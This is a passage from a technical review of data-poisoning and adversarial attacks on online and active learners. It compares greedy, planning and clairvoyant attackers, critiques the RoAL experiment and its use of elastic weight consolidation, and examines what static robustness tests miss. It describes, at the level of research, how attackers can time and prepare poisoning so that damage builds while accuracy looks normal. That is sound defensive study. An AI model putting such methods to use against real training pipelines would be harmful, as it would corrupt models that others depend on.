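Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, attacked linear classifiers that learned from streams of 400 examples. Their attacker knows the entire stream, including its order, and may alter a limited number of examples. They computed how changing each example would affect the final classifier through all later updates. They compared this attacker with one who ignores the order and puts poisoned examples at random positions.

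The experiments used four datasets, including handwritten digits and spam, and each result was averaged over eight runs. The attacks that used the order reduced accuracy more than the one that ignored it, but they were not very effective on a synthetic dataset with only two features.

The best examples to alter depended on how the learner's step size changed. When the step stayed constant or shrank slowly, an attacker who cared only about the final classifier did best to alter examples near the end, because little data followed that could undo the damage. When the step shrank quickly, the best examples to alter were at the start, since the 400th update was 400 times smaller than the first.

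This attacker computes every change before training begins and doesn't need to observe the model afterward, so the attack is fixed in the sense used here for active learning. The experiment measures how much an attacker gains from knowing the training order in advance, but the comparison is confounded because the attacker that ignored the order also used a different method to generate poisoned examples.

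*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless cites the result to support the claim that attackers who react to the learner can be more powerful than those who don't. The paper is mainly about computing bounds on the damage. It also tests three attacks, two of which use the current parameters at every step, but the plots include only the strongest result in each case, so they don't show how much reacting helped.

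### Reacting without planning

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the attacker reacts to the model, and the main comparison is between attackers that plan different distances ahead. The running cost again combines the model's distance from the target with the size of the alterations, and later costs count for less.

The simplest test used a learner that tracks the centres of two groups of points. The true centres were at −1 and +1 and the learner's estimates started at −2 and +2, while the attacker wanted them at −3 and +3. After 500 steps, the total costs were:

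| Attacker | What the attacker uses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 3,643 |
| Greedy | Current model and example, one step at a time | 3,372 |
| Planning | The same, plus 100 simulated future steps, replanned every time | 1,265 |
| Reinforcement learning | A rule learned beforehand, applied to the current model and example | 1,267 |
| Clairvoyant | The actual future data | 1,256 |

The greedy attacker achieved only 11% of the cost reduction that the clairvoyant attacker did, even though it saw the current model at every step. The planning attacker achieved more than 99%. It made large, high-cost changes early to move the estimates quickly, then needed only small changes to keep the estimates in place.

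This happens because the learner's estimates change slowly. Changing an example by one unit shifts an estimate by at most 0.01 in that step, which hardly justifies the change for a greedy attacker. But most of the shift remains for dozens of steps, and an attacker that plans ahead counts the benefit in each of them.

The results were similar in ten tests with real data, five on clustering and five on logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. Greedy attacks did little better than no attack. Planning matched the clairvoyant attacker in all seven tests where it could look 80 steps ahead, but fell short in the three where computing limits restricted it to 20. The greedy attacker may have been at an unfair disadvantage in logistic regression, because the running cost, as printed, scores the model before the altered example has any effect. A greedy attacker then has no reason to alter anything.

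The reinforcement-learning attacker is an intermediate case. The researchers trained its rule once, using 1,000 earlier examples in the real-data tests, and never updated it. The rule still responds to the current model, so its actions change as the model does. An attacker who can see the current model can therefore adapt without running a new optimisation every round.

### A greedy attack that nearly matches the best

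Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about greedy attacks. Their attacker changes labels instead of inputs. If $y$ is the correct label, as a number, and $y^*$ is the one the attacker wants the learner to give, the learner trains on the blend

$$y^\dagger = (1-a)\,y + a\,y^*.$$

The attacker chooses $a$ at each step and pays a cost, set by a parameter $C$, for large values. For a linear learner that trains on very large batches, the best value in the long run is

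$$a = \frac{1}{C+1},$$

and the learner ends up that same fraction of the way from the correct model to the attacker's.

If the attacker wants the opposite of every correct label, the learner's weights end up at $1-2a$ times the correct ones, so there is a sharp threshold at $C=1$. At $C=1.1$, the factor is about 0.05, so the learner's outputs are small but have the right sign, and it classifies everything correctly. At $C=0.9$, the factor is about −0.05 and every answer is wrong. The collapse is more gradual with small batches, but it also appeared when the researchers attacked image classifiers, including large pretrained networks with only the last layer still learning.

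An experiment on artificial data compared four strategies: a constant $a$, a greedy attack, reinforcement learning and a clairvoyant attack. The constant attack was the least effective. For the two simpler learners, the greedy attack came second, just behind the clairvoyant attack. For a small neural network, the clairvoyant attack was too hard to compute.

Much of the disagreement with Zhang and colleagues comes from what "greedy" means. Margiotta and colleagues' greedy attacker looks only one update ahead, but it multiplies the benefit of that update by a weight it sets by simulating the long run. In the linear case, the best weight is roughly the number of updates the learner takes to forget a change, or 50 with their settings. The weight therefore builds a good deal of planning into the attack.

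Comparing the constant and greedy attacks comes closest to measuring what an attacker gains by reacting, but it doesn't isolate that gain, because the greedy attacker sees the incoming examples as well as the model and can change a label more when the example has more influence. With one example per batch and $C=1$, theory predicts that the greedy attack uses an average $a$ of 0.25 and moves the learner 75% of the way to the target, while a constant attack with $a=0.5$ moves it 50% of the way. With batches of ten, the greedy attack moves the learner 55% of the way, compared with 50% for the constant attack, and with very large batches the difference disappears.

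By then the model hardly changes, so most of this advantage must come from tailoring the attack to each example. In the large-batch limit, the best $a$ is the same at every step, so an attacker who computed it beforehand would lose nothing in the long run by never looking at the model again.

### Preparing the model for a later attack

Planning can be more valuable when the attacker wants sudden damage. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 20,000 updates and then attacked it in two ways. In the first, one greedy poisoned batch reduced accuracy from 83.38% to 72.07%. In the second, they poisoned the next 1,000 batches to make the model very sensitive to one particular batch while keeping accuracy about the same. Training on that batch, which was unaltered, then reduced accuracy from 82.09% to 27.66% in a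 single update.

The second attacker altered 1,000 times as many batches, so the difference doesn't measure planning alone. This attacker also had to know the final batch in advance to prepare the model for it. Still, the experiment shows that damage can build up while accuracy on test data looks normal.

These four studies all compare a stronger attacker with a weaker one, but they differ in what separates the two:

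| Study | Weaker attacker | Stronger attacker | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Chaudhuri | Ignores the order of the data | Knows the whole stream in order | Knowledge of the future, and a different optimisation method |
| Zhang and colleagues | Reacts, looks one step ahead | Reacts, looks many steps ahead | Planning |
| Margiotta and colleagues | Changes all labels by the same proportion | Sees the current model and examples | Reacting to the model and to the data |
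| Pang and colleagues | Poisons one batch | Poisons 1,000 batches in preparation for another | Planning, and a larger budget |

### From streams to pools

Müller and Böttinger's result applies directly to active learning, because they attacked an active learner. The stream experiments need more care.

Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker has no counterpart in pool-based active learning, because the order of the examples isn't set before learning starts, as it is in a stream. The model selects examples as it trains, so each poisoned batch can change which ones come next. An attacker who knows the starting model but has to plan the whole attack in advance can predict the first batch, but would have to guess the labels and simulate the retraining to predict the second.

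Their finding that timing matters probably carries over to active learning. Guo and colleagues' CIFAR-10 schedule starts with 1,000 labels and adds 500 per round, so a completely poisoned first batch makes up a third of the training set in round 1, but only 2% once the learner has 25,000 labels. Poisoning early also gives the attacker more chances to influence later selections. However, an active learner normally keeps its old labelled examples and retrains on them, so early poison fades because new data dilutes it, whereas in a stream it fades because the learner moves on to other data.

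The benefit of planning is harder to estimate. An attacker with access to a closed pool can see every input the learner might request, whereas Zhang and colleagues' attacker had to simulate future examples from past ones. But the pool attacker doesn't know which inputs the learner will choose. The greedy attacker's weakness may also matter less when a round of retraining moves the model much further than one small update.

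Pang and colleagues' attack stores its preparation in the model's parameters. This could work against a learner like the one Zhi and colleagues attacked, which continues training from the previous round's parameters. A learner that starts from new random parameters every round would erase the preparation, though the poisoned examples would remain in its training set.

The sharp threshold depends on false labels, which a clean-label attacker can't supply. A related result from Margiotta and colleagues may still be relevant. When their attacker could alter only a tenth of each large batch, the penalty for changing labels had to be ten times smaller for the attack to have the same effect. The attacker's share of a data stream therefore limits the damage, but an active learner's ranking can raise that share.

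In Hu and Duan's experiments, a learner that stored clean examples and mixed them into later training did better than one that only limited how far its parameters could move, as long as the attacker poisoned few of the datasets. When attacks were frequent, it did significantly worse. An active learner also keeps its old examples, but it can be sure that they are clean only if it had them before the attack began.

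None of these studies compares fixed and recomputed perturbations on the same active learner. Zhi and colleagues came closest, but did not report re-optimising their leftover poisoned images for the updated model. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) still lists poisoning that evolves with the model's updates as a subject for future research.

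## The rotating-attack experiment and the forgetting explanation

Although their paper gives the max-loss formula, Fajri and colleagues tested an active learner, RoAL, against five attack methods in a preset order. They reported that it was more robust than six other methods. RoAL ranks the pool by entropy and adds a penalty that discourages changes to important parameters. The researchers credit the penalty with preventing catastrophic forgetting, in which a network abruptly loses an earlier ability while learning something new.

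### Ten rounds and five attacks

The experiment used six image datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and Caltech101 (objects in 101 categories). A small six-layer network started with 400 labelled images and received 200 more in each of ten rounds, for a total of 2,400. The researchers repeated the experiment ten times.

The attack method changed every round, in this order:

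1. PGD.
2. Jitter, which Fajri and colleagues describe as adding random noise to the image.
3. FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.
4. VNI-FGSM, a multi-step relative of the fast gradient sign method.
5. PGDL2, which is PGD with the budget measured by Euclidean length.

Rounds 6 to 10 repeated the sequence. The researchers do not state a perturbation budget for any of the attacks, so readers cannot tell how strong each one was.

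RoAL's competitors included random selection, plain entropy selection, DRE, and MCP, a method that spreads its choices evenly over the boundaries between classes. Fajri and colleagues single out DRE and MCP as the best of them and give RoAL's gains in robust accuracy as relative percentages. Assuming that the underlying scores have two decimals, as in the paper's other tables, it is possible to work backwards to scores that fit:

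| Dataset | Gain over DRE | Gain over MCP | Scores that fit (RoAL, DRE, MCP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% | 12.05% | 0.93, 0.93, 0.83 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 14.29% | 3.70% | 0.56, 0.49, 0.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | 21.62% | 18.42% | 0.45, 0.37, 0.38 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.41% | 8.33% | 0.39, 0.37, 0.36 |
| SVHN | 14.29% | 9.09% | 0.48, 0.42, 0.44 |
| Caltech101 | 9.68% | 13.33% | 0.34, 0.31, 0.30 |
| Average | 10.88% | 10.82% | |

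On SVHN, other scores in the same proportions would fit equally well. With the scores shown, RoAL leads DRE by about four percentage points on average and MCP by about five. The tables don't show how much results varied over the ten repetitions, so it is unclear whether the smaller leads are more than noise.

The CIFAR-10 score of 0.45 matches a score the researchers report elsewhere for round 10, when they tested with PGDL2. This attack seems to have been weak, since RoAL's accuracy on CIFAR-100 peaked at 0.42, only three points above its robust accuracy. By comparison, Guo and colleagues' adversarially trained network lost half its accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

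### Which data the attacks changed

Fajri and colleagues describe the role of the attacks in three incompatible ways. When they describe the procedure, they say that each round's attack perturbs part of the labelled set and that the learner trains on both the clean images and the perturbed copies. When they describe the attacks, they say they apply them during training "to the unlabeled datasets". In the pseudocode, the learner trains, selects images and receives their labels before the round's attack is chosen, and the attack is used only to test the model.

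| What the attack perturbs | Effect on selection | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| The pool, before selection | Direct | Through the images selected |
| Labelled images | Only through the retrained model | Direct |
| Test images | None | None |

The formula fits only an attack on the pool before selection, but the detailed description of the procedure suggests that the attack is applied to labelled images. If the pseudocode is right, the learner never trains on an attacked image, so changing the attack can't make it forget anything.

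On any of these readings, the schedule is set without regard to the model, although PGD's perturbations depend on the current weights. An adaptive attacker could try all five methods each round and keep the most damaging one. This schedule ends on PGDL2 regardless of the model's weaknesses at that point.

### Elastic weight consolidation

The penalty in RoAL is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, designed for networks that learn one task after another without returning to earlier data. Suppose a network has learned task A, ending with parameters $\theta^*_A$, and now has to learn task B. EWC minimises

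$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})^2.$$

The first term is the loss on the new task. The second penalises changes in each parameter from its old value, in proportion to the parameter's importance $F_i$ for the old task. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one.

The importances come from the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's predicted probabilities are to each parameter. $F_i$ is usually the average squared derivative of the log-probability of a label with respect to $\theta_i$. The justification is Bayesian, with what the network learned from task A serving as the prior for task B. EWC approximates that prior by a Gaussian centered at $\theta^*_A$, narrow for parameters with high Fisher information and wide for the rest.

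A network with two parameters shows the effect. Both parameters are 0 after task A, and the loss for task B, $\frac12(\theta_1-1)^2 + \frac12(\theta_2-1)^2$, is lowest when both are 1. If $F_1 = 9$, $F_2 = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the penalized loss is lowest at $\theta_i = 1/(1+\lambda F_i)$. The first parameter, which is more important to task A, moves only to 0.10, while the second moves to 0.91. A uniform penalty of the same average strength would hold both at 0.18, so the network would barely learn task B.

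Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw this difference in a real network. They made a series of tasks from MNIST by giving each task its own fixed reordering of the image pixels. With ordinary training, the network forgot the first task, and with a uniform penalty, it was too constrained to learn the second. With EWC, it learned several tasks in turn and kept its accuracy on the early ones. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, found much less forgetting with EWC than with ordinary training, though the network learned new tasks slightly less well.

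In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, van de Ven (2025) split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) raised average accuracy after all five tasks from 69.5% to between 83.3% and 84.9%, depending on how he computed the Fisher information.

### A learner that keeps its data

In all these tests, the network loses access to the old data when a new task begins. Kirkpatrick and colleagues note that forgetting does not occur when training mixes data from all the tasks, because the network can then find parameters that suit them all. Similarly, an active learner keeps every labelled example and trains on the whole set each round, so it is unlikely to forget how to recognise a cat. It could still lose its robustness to an earlier attack if it discards the perturbed copies from that round. Fajri and colleagues do not explain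 whether their learner discards them.

Keeping the data also undermines the Bayesian justification for the penalty. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had described a separate penalty for every earlier task. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, examined this approach with three or more tasks. The parameters learned on task B were already held close to those from task A, so penalties around both sets count task A's data twice. Huszár instead proposed a single penalty, anchored at the latest parameters. *Correlation of the importances of neural network weights calculated by modern methods* (2022) cites a reply in which Kirkpatrick and colleagues defend the original penalty as "empirically valid" in the title.

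RoAL's pseudocode stores only the previous round's parameters, so it avoids the mistake that Huszár identified. But it counts data twice in another way, because the old examples remain in the training loss and the penalty is computed from those same examples. In Huszár's derivation, the penalty stands in for data that is no longer available, and a learner that returns to an old dataset should drop the corresponding penalty. EWC may still help RoAL by slowing changes to a network trained on few labels, but that is a different benefit from retaining what was learned from lost data.

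### How much the penalty mattered

Fajri and colleagues tested ten values of $\lambda$ on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy in four of the ten rounds was:

| $\lambda$ | Round 1 (PGD) | Round 5 (PGDL2) | Round 6 (PGD) | Round 10 (PGDL2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
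| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.47 |

The researchers conclude that a small $\lambda$ lets the network forget quickly and a larger one helps it retain what it learned. The final scores are higher at larger values, but nearly all of the increase comes between 0.4 and 0.5, where the score almost doubles. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.4 changes almost nothing, and neither does raising it from 0.5 to 1.0. The strength of the penalty changes smoothly with $\lambda$, so the jump needs an explanation, and the researchers don't give one.

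Most of the gap also opens surprisingly late, in rounds 9 and 10. In round 8, scores for all ten values lie between 0.20 and 0.26, with no clear advantage for a strong penalty. If the penalty worked by preserving robustness to earlier attacks, the gap should already be wide by round 6, when the first attack returns.

The comparison with other methods is also puzzling. With $\lambda = 0.1$, RoAL is close to an entropy-based learner without EWC, and it reached 0.23. DRE and MCP, which don't use EWC, seem to have reached 0.37 and 0.38. Either entropy-based selection is much worse without a strong penalty, which would fit Guo and colleagues' results, or the two experiments differed in some other way.

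The choice of $\lambda = 0.5$ does not carry over easily to another implementation. Van de Ven found that the best value can differ by orders of magnitude between ways of computing the Fisher information. One common shortcut averages the gradients of many examples before squaring them. If two examples have gradients of +1 and −1 for a parameter, the average of the squares is 1, but the square of the average is 0, so the shortcut makes the parameter look unimportant. RoAL's updated formula, read literally, squares the gradient of the total loss and would have this problem. The range from 0.1 to 1.0 could then cover only a small part of the values worth trying.

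### Weak points of the importance estimates

Even a careful implementation of EWC can underestimate how much some parameters matter. The Fisher information is computed from squared gradients, and for a classifier each gradient is proportional to the difference between the predicted probability and the label. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.5, the squared difference is 0.25. At 0.99 it is 0.0001, which is 2,500 times smaller. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, conclude that EWC gives too little protection to the knowledge behind a network's high-confidence predictions.

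In a test on a network that learned four tasks combining images and text, accuracy on the second task fell from 72.9% to 52.1% by the end of the series with ordinary EWC. With the proposed correction, which reverses the signs of the class scores before computing importance, it fell from 72.8% to 66.5%.

In *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, Wiest (2026) traces the problem to the scale of each example's loss gradient and removes it for other kinds of loss as well. On ImageNet-R, a test with varied renderings of objects, the change raised accuracy by 2.0 percentage points over EWC (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.1).

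Both criticisms apply to RoAL, whose network can probably fit a few hundred labelled images with high confidence. Wiest also found that corrupted examples with high losses dominate EWC's estimates. If max-loss perturbations are present when the learner computes the Fisher information, EWC could protect the parameters that respond most to the attack. Whether this helps or harms the network depends on whether it has learned to resist those perturbations or has merely been misled by them.

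*Affect and Effect* (2026), on recognising emotions from brain recordings, argues that random variation dominates the usual estimate when there are few examples. RoAL starts with only 400, which may add noise. But van de Ven got 84.6% on the split CIFAR-10 test with 500 examples, almost as much as with the full data, when he averaged over every possible label instead of using only the true one, so the number of examples alone may not be the main difficulty.

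Over many rounds, the penalty can also make learning too slow. *NORACL* (2026) derives, for a simplified network of fixed size, that under EWC the network takes in a steadily smaller share of new information as tasks accumulate. In active learning, this would make later labels less useful, though they cost as much as the first ones.

EWC was not designed to withstand attackers. Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020) point out in *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners* that methods for preventing forgetting typically don't account for malicious attacks, and they study how backdoor attacks can exploit EWC.

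### The fall in round 6

Fajri and colleagues' main evidence of forgetting is a substantial drop in every method's robust accuracy in round 6. The learners had trained under PGDL2 in round 5 and then faced PGD, and the researchers suggest this change could have caused catastrophic forgetting. They credit EWC with keeping RoAL stable.

The test attack changed at the same time as the model. Write $R_t(k)$ for the robust accuracy of the model from round $t$ against attack $k$. The change from round 5 to round 6 then has two parts:

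$$R_6(\text{PGD}) - R_5(\text{PGDL2}) = \underbrace{R_6(\text{PGD}) - R_5(\text{PGD})}_{\text{change in the model}} + \underbrace{R_5(\text{PGD}) - R_5(\text{PGDL2})}_{\text{change in the test}}.$$

Suppose robust accuracy falls from 0.20 to 0.16, as it did with $\lambda = 0.1$. If the round 5 model would have scored 0.14 against PGD, the model improved by two points and the harder test hid the improvement. If it would have scored 0.19, the model became less robust. The researchers could have measured the missing score, $R_5(\text{PGD})$, without retraining. Testing every model against all five attacks would have taken 50 scores per run instead of ten.

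A harder test is a likely explanation. In experiments with different numbers of initial labels, Fajri and colleagues found that robust accuracy was highest under PGDL2. This comparison is confounded because PGDL2 always comes last in the cycle, when the learner has the most labels. But the learner had 200 more labels when it faced PGD in round 6 than when it faced PGDL2 in round 5, and it still scored no higher for six of the ten values of $\lambda$.

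The CIFAR-10 results also suggest that the network had little to forget. In round 1, robust accuracy against PGD was 0.10 for nine of the ten values, which is what a classifier would get by always giving the same answer. By round 6 it had risen for all ten. The network could still have forgotten between rounds 5 and 6 if training on other attacks had built up resistance to PGD by then, but that resistance was not measured.

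Some results fit the forgetting explanation. With $\lambda$ of 0.5 or more, robust accuracy never fell from round 5 to round 6, while it fell by four or five points for three of the four smaller values. However, average robust accuracy in round 6 was only about three points higher for the larger values (0.20 versus 0.17), with no indication of how much scores varied by chance. RoAL's results with other acquisition functions are also mixed. From round 5 to round 6, robust accuracy rose with four of the five functions and fell from 0.24 to 0.18 with margin sampling.

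### Measuring forgetting attack by attack

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, measured the missing quantity in a related setting. A defender already using a robust model learns of a new kind of attack and has to adapt the model quickly, a process the researchers call continual robust training. The setting involves no active learning, and the defender has the full set of labelled images throughout.

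They trained a network on CIFAR-10 against PGD with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. They then fine-tuned it for ten passes through the data on each of three new attacks in turn: StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly; an $\ell_\infty$ attack with a budget of 8 brightness levels; and ReColor, which changes colours. After every step, they tested the model against all four. Each cell shows robust accuracy without and then with a regulariser that they designed to reduce forgetting:

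| Latest attack in training | $\ell_2$ | StAdv | $\ell_\infty$ | ReColor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | 69.7 / 69.8 | 2.1 / 48.2 | 28.4 / 34.0 | 44.9 / 65.5 |
| StAdv | 45.5 / 62.2 | 54.5 / 61.5 | 6.1 / 21.4 | 42.0 / 70.9 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 70.5 / 69.2 | 11.2 / 47.3 | 41.6 / 42.1 | 63.5 / 68.6 |
| ReColor | 66.5 / 61.6 | 3.9 / 25.8 | 29.6 / 27.4 | 69.0 / 69.3 |

In the first row, the same unregularised network gets 69.7% against the $\ell_2$ attack and 28.4% against the $\ell_\infty$ attack, a difference of 41 points without any forgetting. This is the same switch of norms as in RoAL's round 6. The attack used in training doesn't fully explain the difference, because another network trained only against the $\ell_\infty$ attack still did better against $\ell_2$ (59.4%) than against $\ell_\infty$ (51.0%).

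The difference comes partly from the budgets. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing each by 8 levels out of 255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 1.74, or 3.5 times the $\ell_2$ budget. With other budgets, the $\ell_2$ attack could be harder. Fajri and colleagues' missing budgets are therefore needed to interpret the fall.

The columns show forgetting. Accuracy against $\ell_2$ fell from 69.7% to 45.5% after fine-tuning on StAdv, and accuracy against StAdv fell from 54.5% to 11.2% after fine-tuning on $\ell_\infty$. The defender still had every clean image, so keeping the clean data does not by itself protect robustness to earlier attacks. Fajri and colleagues' concern is therefore plausible for a learner that trains only on the newest perturbations.

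Forgetting also depends on how similar the attacks are. Fine-tuning on $\ell_\infty$ nearly eliminated robustness to StAdv but raised accuracy against $\ell_2$ from 45.5% back to 70.5%. PGD and PGDL2 are similar in the same way, so severe forgetting is unlikely between rounds 5 and 6.

### Limiting how far an attack can move the output

EWC restricts changes to the parameters. Dai and colleagues' regulariser instead restricts how far an attack can move the model's logits, the raw class scores that the network turns into probabilities. Let $h(x)$ be the logits for input $x$. Among all the altered versions $z$ of $x$ that the attack allows, the one that moves the logits furthest moves them by

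$$d(x) = \max_{z}\, \lVert h(z) - h(x) \rVert_2.$$

The penalty is the average of $d(x)$ over the training images. The developer adds it, with a weight, to the usual adversarial training loss.

A theorem motivates this choice. Let $d_1(x)$ and $d_2(x)$ be the values of $d(x)$ for two different attacks, and let $\mathcal{L}_1$ and $\mathcal{L}_2$ be the model's average losses under those attacks. With probability at least $1-\rho$ over a random sample of $n$ inputs,

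$$\mathcal{L}_1 - \mathcal{L}_2 \le \frac{M_1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(d_1(x_i) + d_2(x_i)\big) + M_2\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\rho)}{2n}}.$$

Here $M_1$ bounds how quickly the loss can change with the logits, and $M_2$ is the largest possible loss. If neither attack can move the logits far, both losses stay close to the loss on clean inputs, and therefore close to each other. The last term accounts for sampling error and shrinks as $n$ grows.

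The bound limits the gap between the attacks but doesn't guarantee that the model is robust. A model that gives identical logits for every input has no gap but is useless, so training must combine the penalty with a loss that rewards correct answers. The bound also doesn't directly cover accuracy, because the number of errors can jump when a tiny change in the logits moves an input across the decision boundary.

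The regulariser reduced forgetting. After fine-tuning on StAdv, accuracy against $\ell_2$ attacks was 62.2% with the regulariser and 45.5% without it. The regulariser also raised the initial model's accuracy against StAdv, which that model had not yet been trained on, from 2.1% to 48.2%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 91.2% to 89.4%.

Practising earlier attacks again protected the model better than the regulariser alone. At the end of the sequence, Dai and colleagues counted an image as correct only if the model withstood all four attacks on it:

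| Fine-tuning method | Correct under all four attacks | Time for the last update |
|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 2.5% | 3.1 hours |
| Newest attack only, with regulariser | 19.2% | 4.2 hours |
| One known attack per batch, chosen more often if the model does badly on it | 29.4% | 2.3 hours |
| The same, with regulariser | 34.9% | 3.4 hours |
| Every known attack on every image, training on the worst | 36.0% | 8.5 hours |

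An active learner could use the same remedy by regenerating perturbations with all five methods each round, or by choosing among them at random. This would address forgetting more directly than EWC, without estimating each parameter's importance. It might be slower, but the extra time would be small with only 2,400 labelled images.

The regulariser doesn't always give the best results. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training from scratch on all the attacks worked better than successive updates. The researchers leave open which approach is best in general.

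### The comparisons RoAL still needs

The August 2024 version of Fajri and colleagues' paper appears to be the latest, and no one seems to have independently replicated it. A replication would need several comparisons that the original lacks.

A learner that trains without any attack would show whether perturbed copies do harm at all, since adversarial training normally raises robust accuracy. A second learner could face PGD in all ten rounds, with the same number of perturbed copies. Fajri and colleagues argue that changing attacks are more harmful than constant ones, but they never compared the two on the same learner. Both learners should face the same tests as RoAL, so that differences in their scores don't come from differences in the test attacks.

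Isolating the effect of EWC also requires a run of RoAL with $\lambda = 0$. The entropy baseline is close to such a run because it ranks the pool in the same way. If the baseline also trained on the same perturbed copies, RoAL's advantage over it would show that EWC improved the final result, but not why. A run with a uniform penalty on all parameters would help explain the improvement. If the uniform penalty helped as much as EWC, that would suggest that the network only needed to change more slowly and that the Fisher weights were unnecessary.

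Finally, the order of the attacks should vary. Fajri and colleagues call it random but fix one sequence so that others can reproduce the results. Round 6 therefore always uses PGD, and the effect of the attack can't be separated from the effect of the round. Over the ten repetitions, each of the five attacks could have appeared exactly twice in every round. If robust accuracy fell wherever PGD followed PGDL2 but rose wherever PGDL2 followed PGD, the difficulty of the test would be a simpler explanation than forgetting.

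## What static robustness tests measure, and what an adaptive test would need

Fajri and colleagues scored RoAL by its accuracy and robust accuracy in each round. Neither measure shows which images the learner selected or how many labels it wasted, although an attacker who alters the pool affects selection first. Most robustness tests miss this too because they hold the model, the altered data or the attack method fixed.

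| Static test | Changed selections | Wasted labels | Slower learning | Damage that builds across rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy of the finished model | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Visible only if it lowers the final score |
| One poisoned pool prepared in advance | Visible if the tester records them | Visible if the tester records selections | Visible if the tester scores every round | Visible for an attacker who never responds |
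| Same attack method every round, on labelled or test images | Hidden | Hidden | Visible | Visible only if the attack enters training |

### Robust accuracy of the finished model

In the most common test, the learner uses up its label budget, then the tester perturbs the test images and counts how many the final model classifies correctly. If the tester states the attack, the norm and the perturbation budget, this count is a good estimate of how well the deployed model resists that evasion attack. The count depends only on the final parameters, so it can't show how many labels the learner used to reach them.

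*CÆNL* (Alqithami, October 2026) shows how little we can learn about active learning from such a score. Alqithami compared 12 combinations of selection rule and training penalty on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with six random seeds for each. Nobody tampered with the pool, and the learners did not use adversarial training. After labelling 60% of the pool, they reached average clean accuracies of 69.3% to 73.4%. Under AutoAttack with a budget of 8 brightness levels, each final model classified at most one of 5,000 test images correctly.

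Alqithami tested whether more compact groups of features make a model robust and found that they did not. But the same test could not detect an attack on the pool, because the score is already so low that an attack could barely reduce it. Guo and colleagues had found similarly low scores without adversarial training.

Adversarial training raises a model's score on a static robustness test, but the model can still pass after an attack has made the learner waste labels. Suppose a developer requires 35% robust accuracy and has paid for 25,000 labels. The learner would reach that accuracy with 15,000 labels without an attack and 24,000 with one. The model passes in both cases, although the attack makes the learner use 9,000 more labels.

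The test can also miss a backdoor like the one Zhi and colleagues planted, because ordinary adversarial test images don't contain the trigger.

### How a good final score hides delay

*The Speed-up Factor* (Kath, Gouvêa and Sonntag, 2026) notes that differences between selection methods usually shrink in later rounds as all of them approach the same accuracy. It reviews 306 papers that tested selection methods. Of these, 169 compared final performance at a fixed label budget, but only 26 compared the number of labels needed to reach a given performance. Most (271) plotted a learning curve, which shows any delay in learning but leaves readers to judge its size by eye.

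One simple learning curve that Kath and colleagues discuss is

$$p(x) = a\left(1-e^{-x/b}\right),$$

where $x$ is the number of labels, $a$ is the highest accuracy the learner can reach and $b$ sets how slowly it gets there. Suppose $a$ is 90% and an attack doubles $b$ from 1,000 to 2,000:

| Labels | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with attack | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 77.8% | 56.9% | 20.9 |
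| 5,000 | 89.4% | 82.6% | 6.8 |
| 10,000 | 90.0% | 89.4% | 0.6 |

The attacked learner needed 4,394 labels to reach 80% accuracy, twice the 2,197 it needed without the attack. A tester who scored only the final model would probably miss this delay and dismiss the gap of 0.6 points as noise. The same tester would probably also miss the delay and recovery that Miller and colleagues saw in their two-cloud test.

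Delay matters because the reason for using active learning is to save labels. The review *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) reports an average saving of 64% over random selection in seven studies. At that rate, a task that needs 1,000 labels with random selection would need 360 with active learning. An attack that raised the number back to 1,000 would remove the whole saving without lowering the final accuracy.

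Even without an attack, the ranking of two methods can depend on when the tester stops. In Alqithami's ten-seed comparison on one network, entropy selection with an adaptive training penalty was 0.36 percentage points less accurate than entropy selection alone with 20% of the pool labelled, but 1.74 points more accurate with 60% labelled. The difference at 20% is small and may be due to chance.

### One poisoned pool prepared in advance

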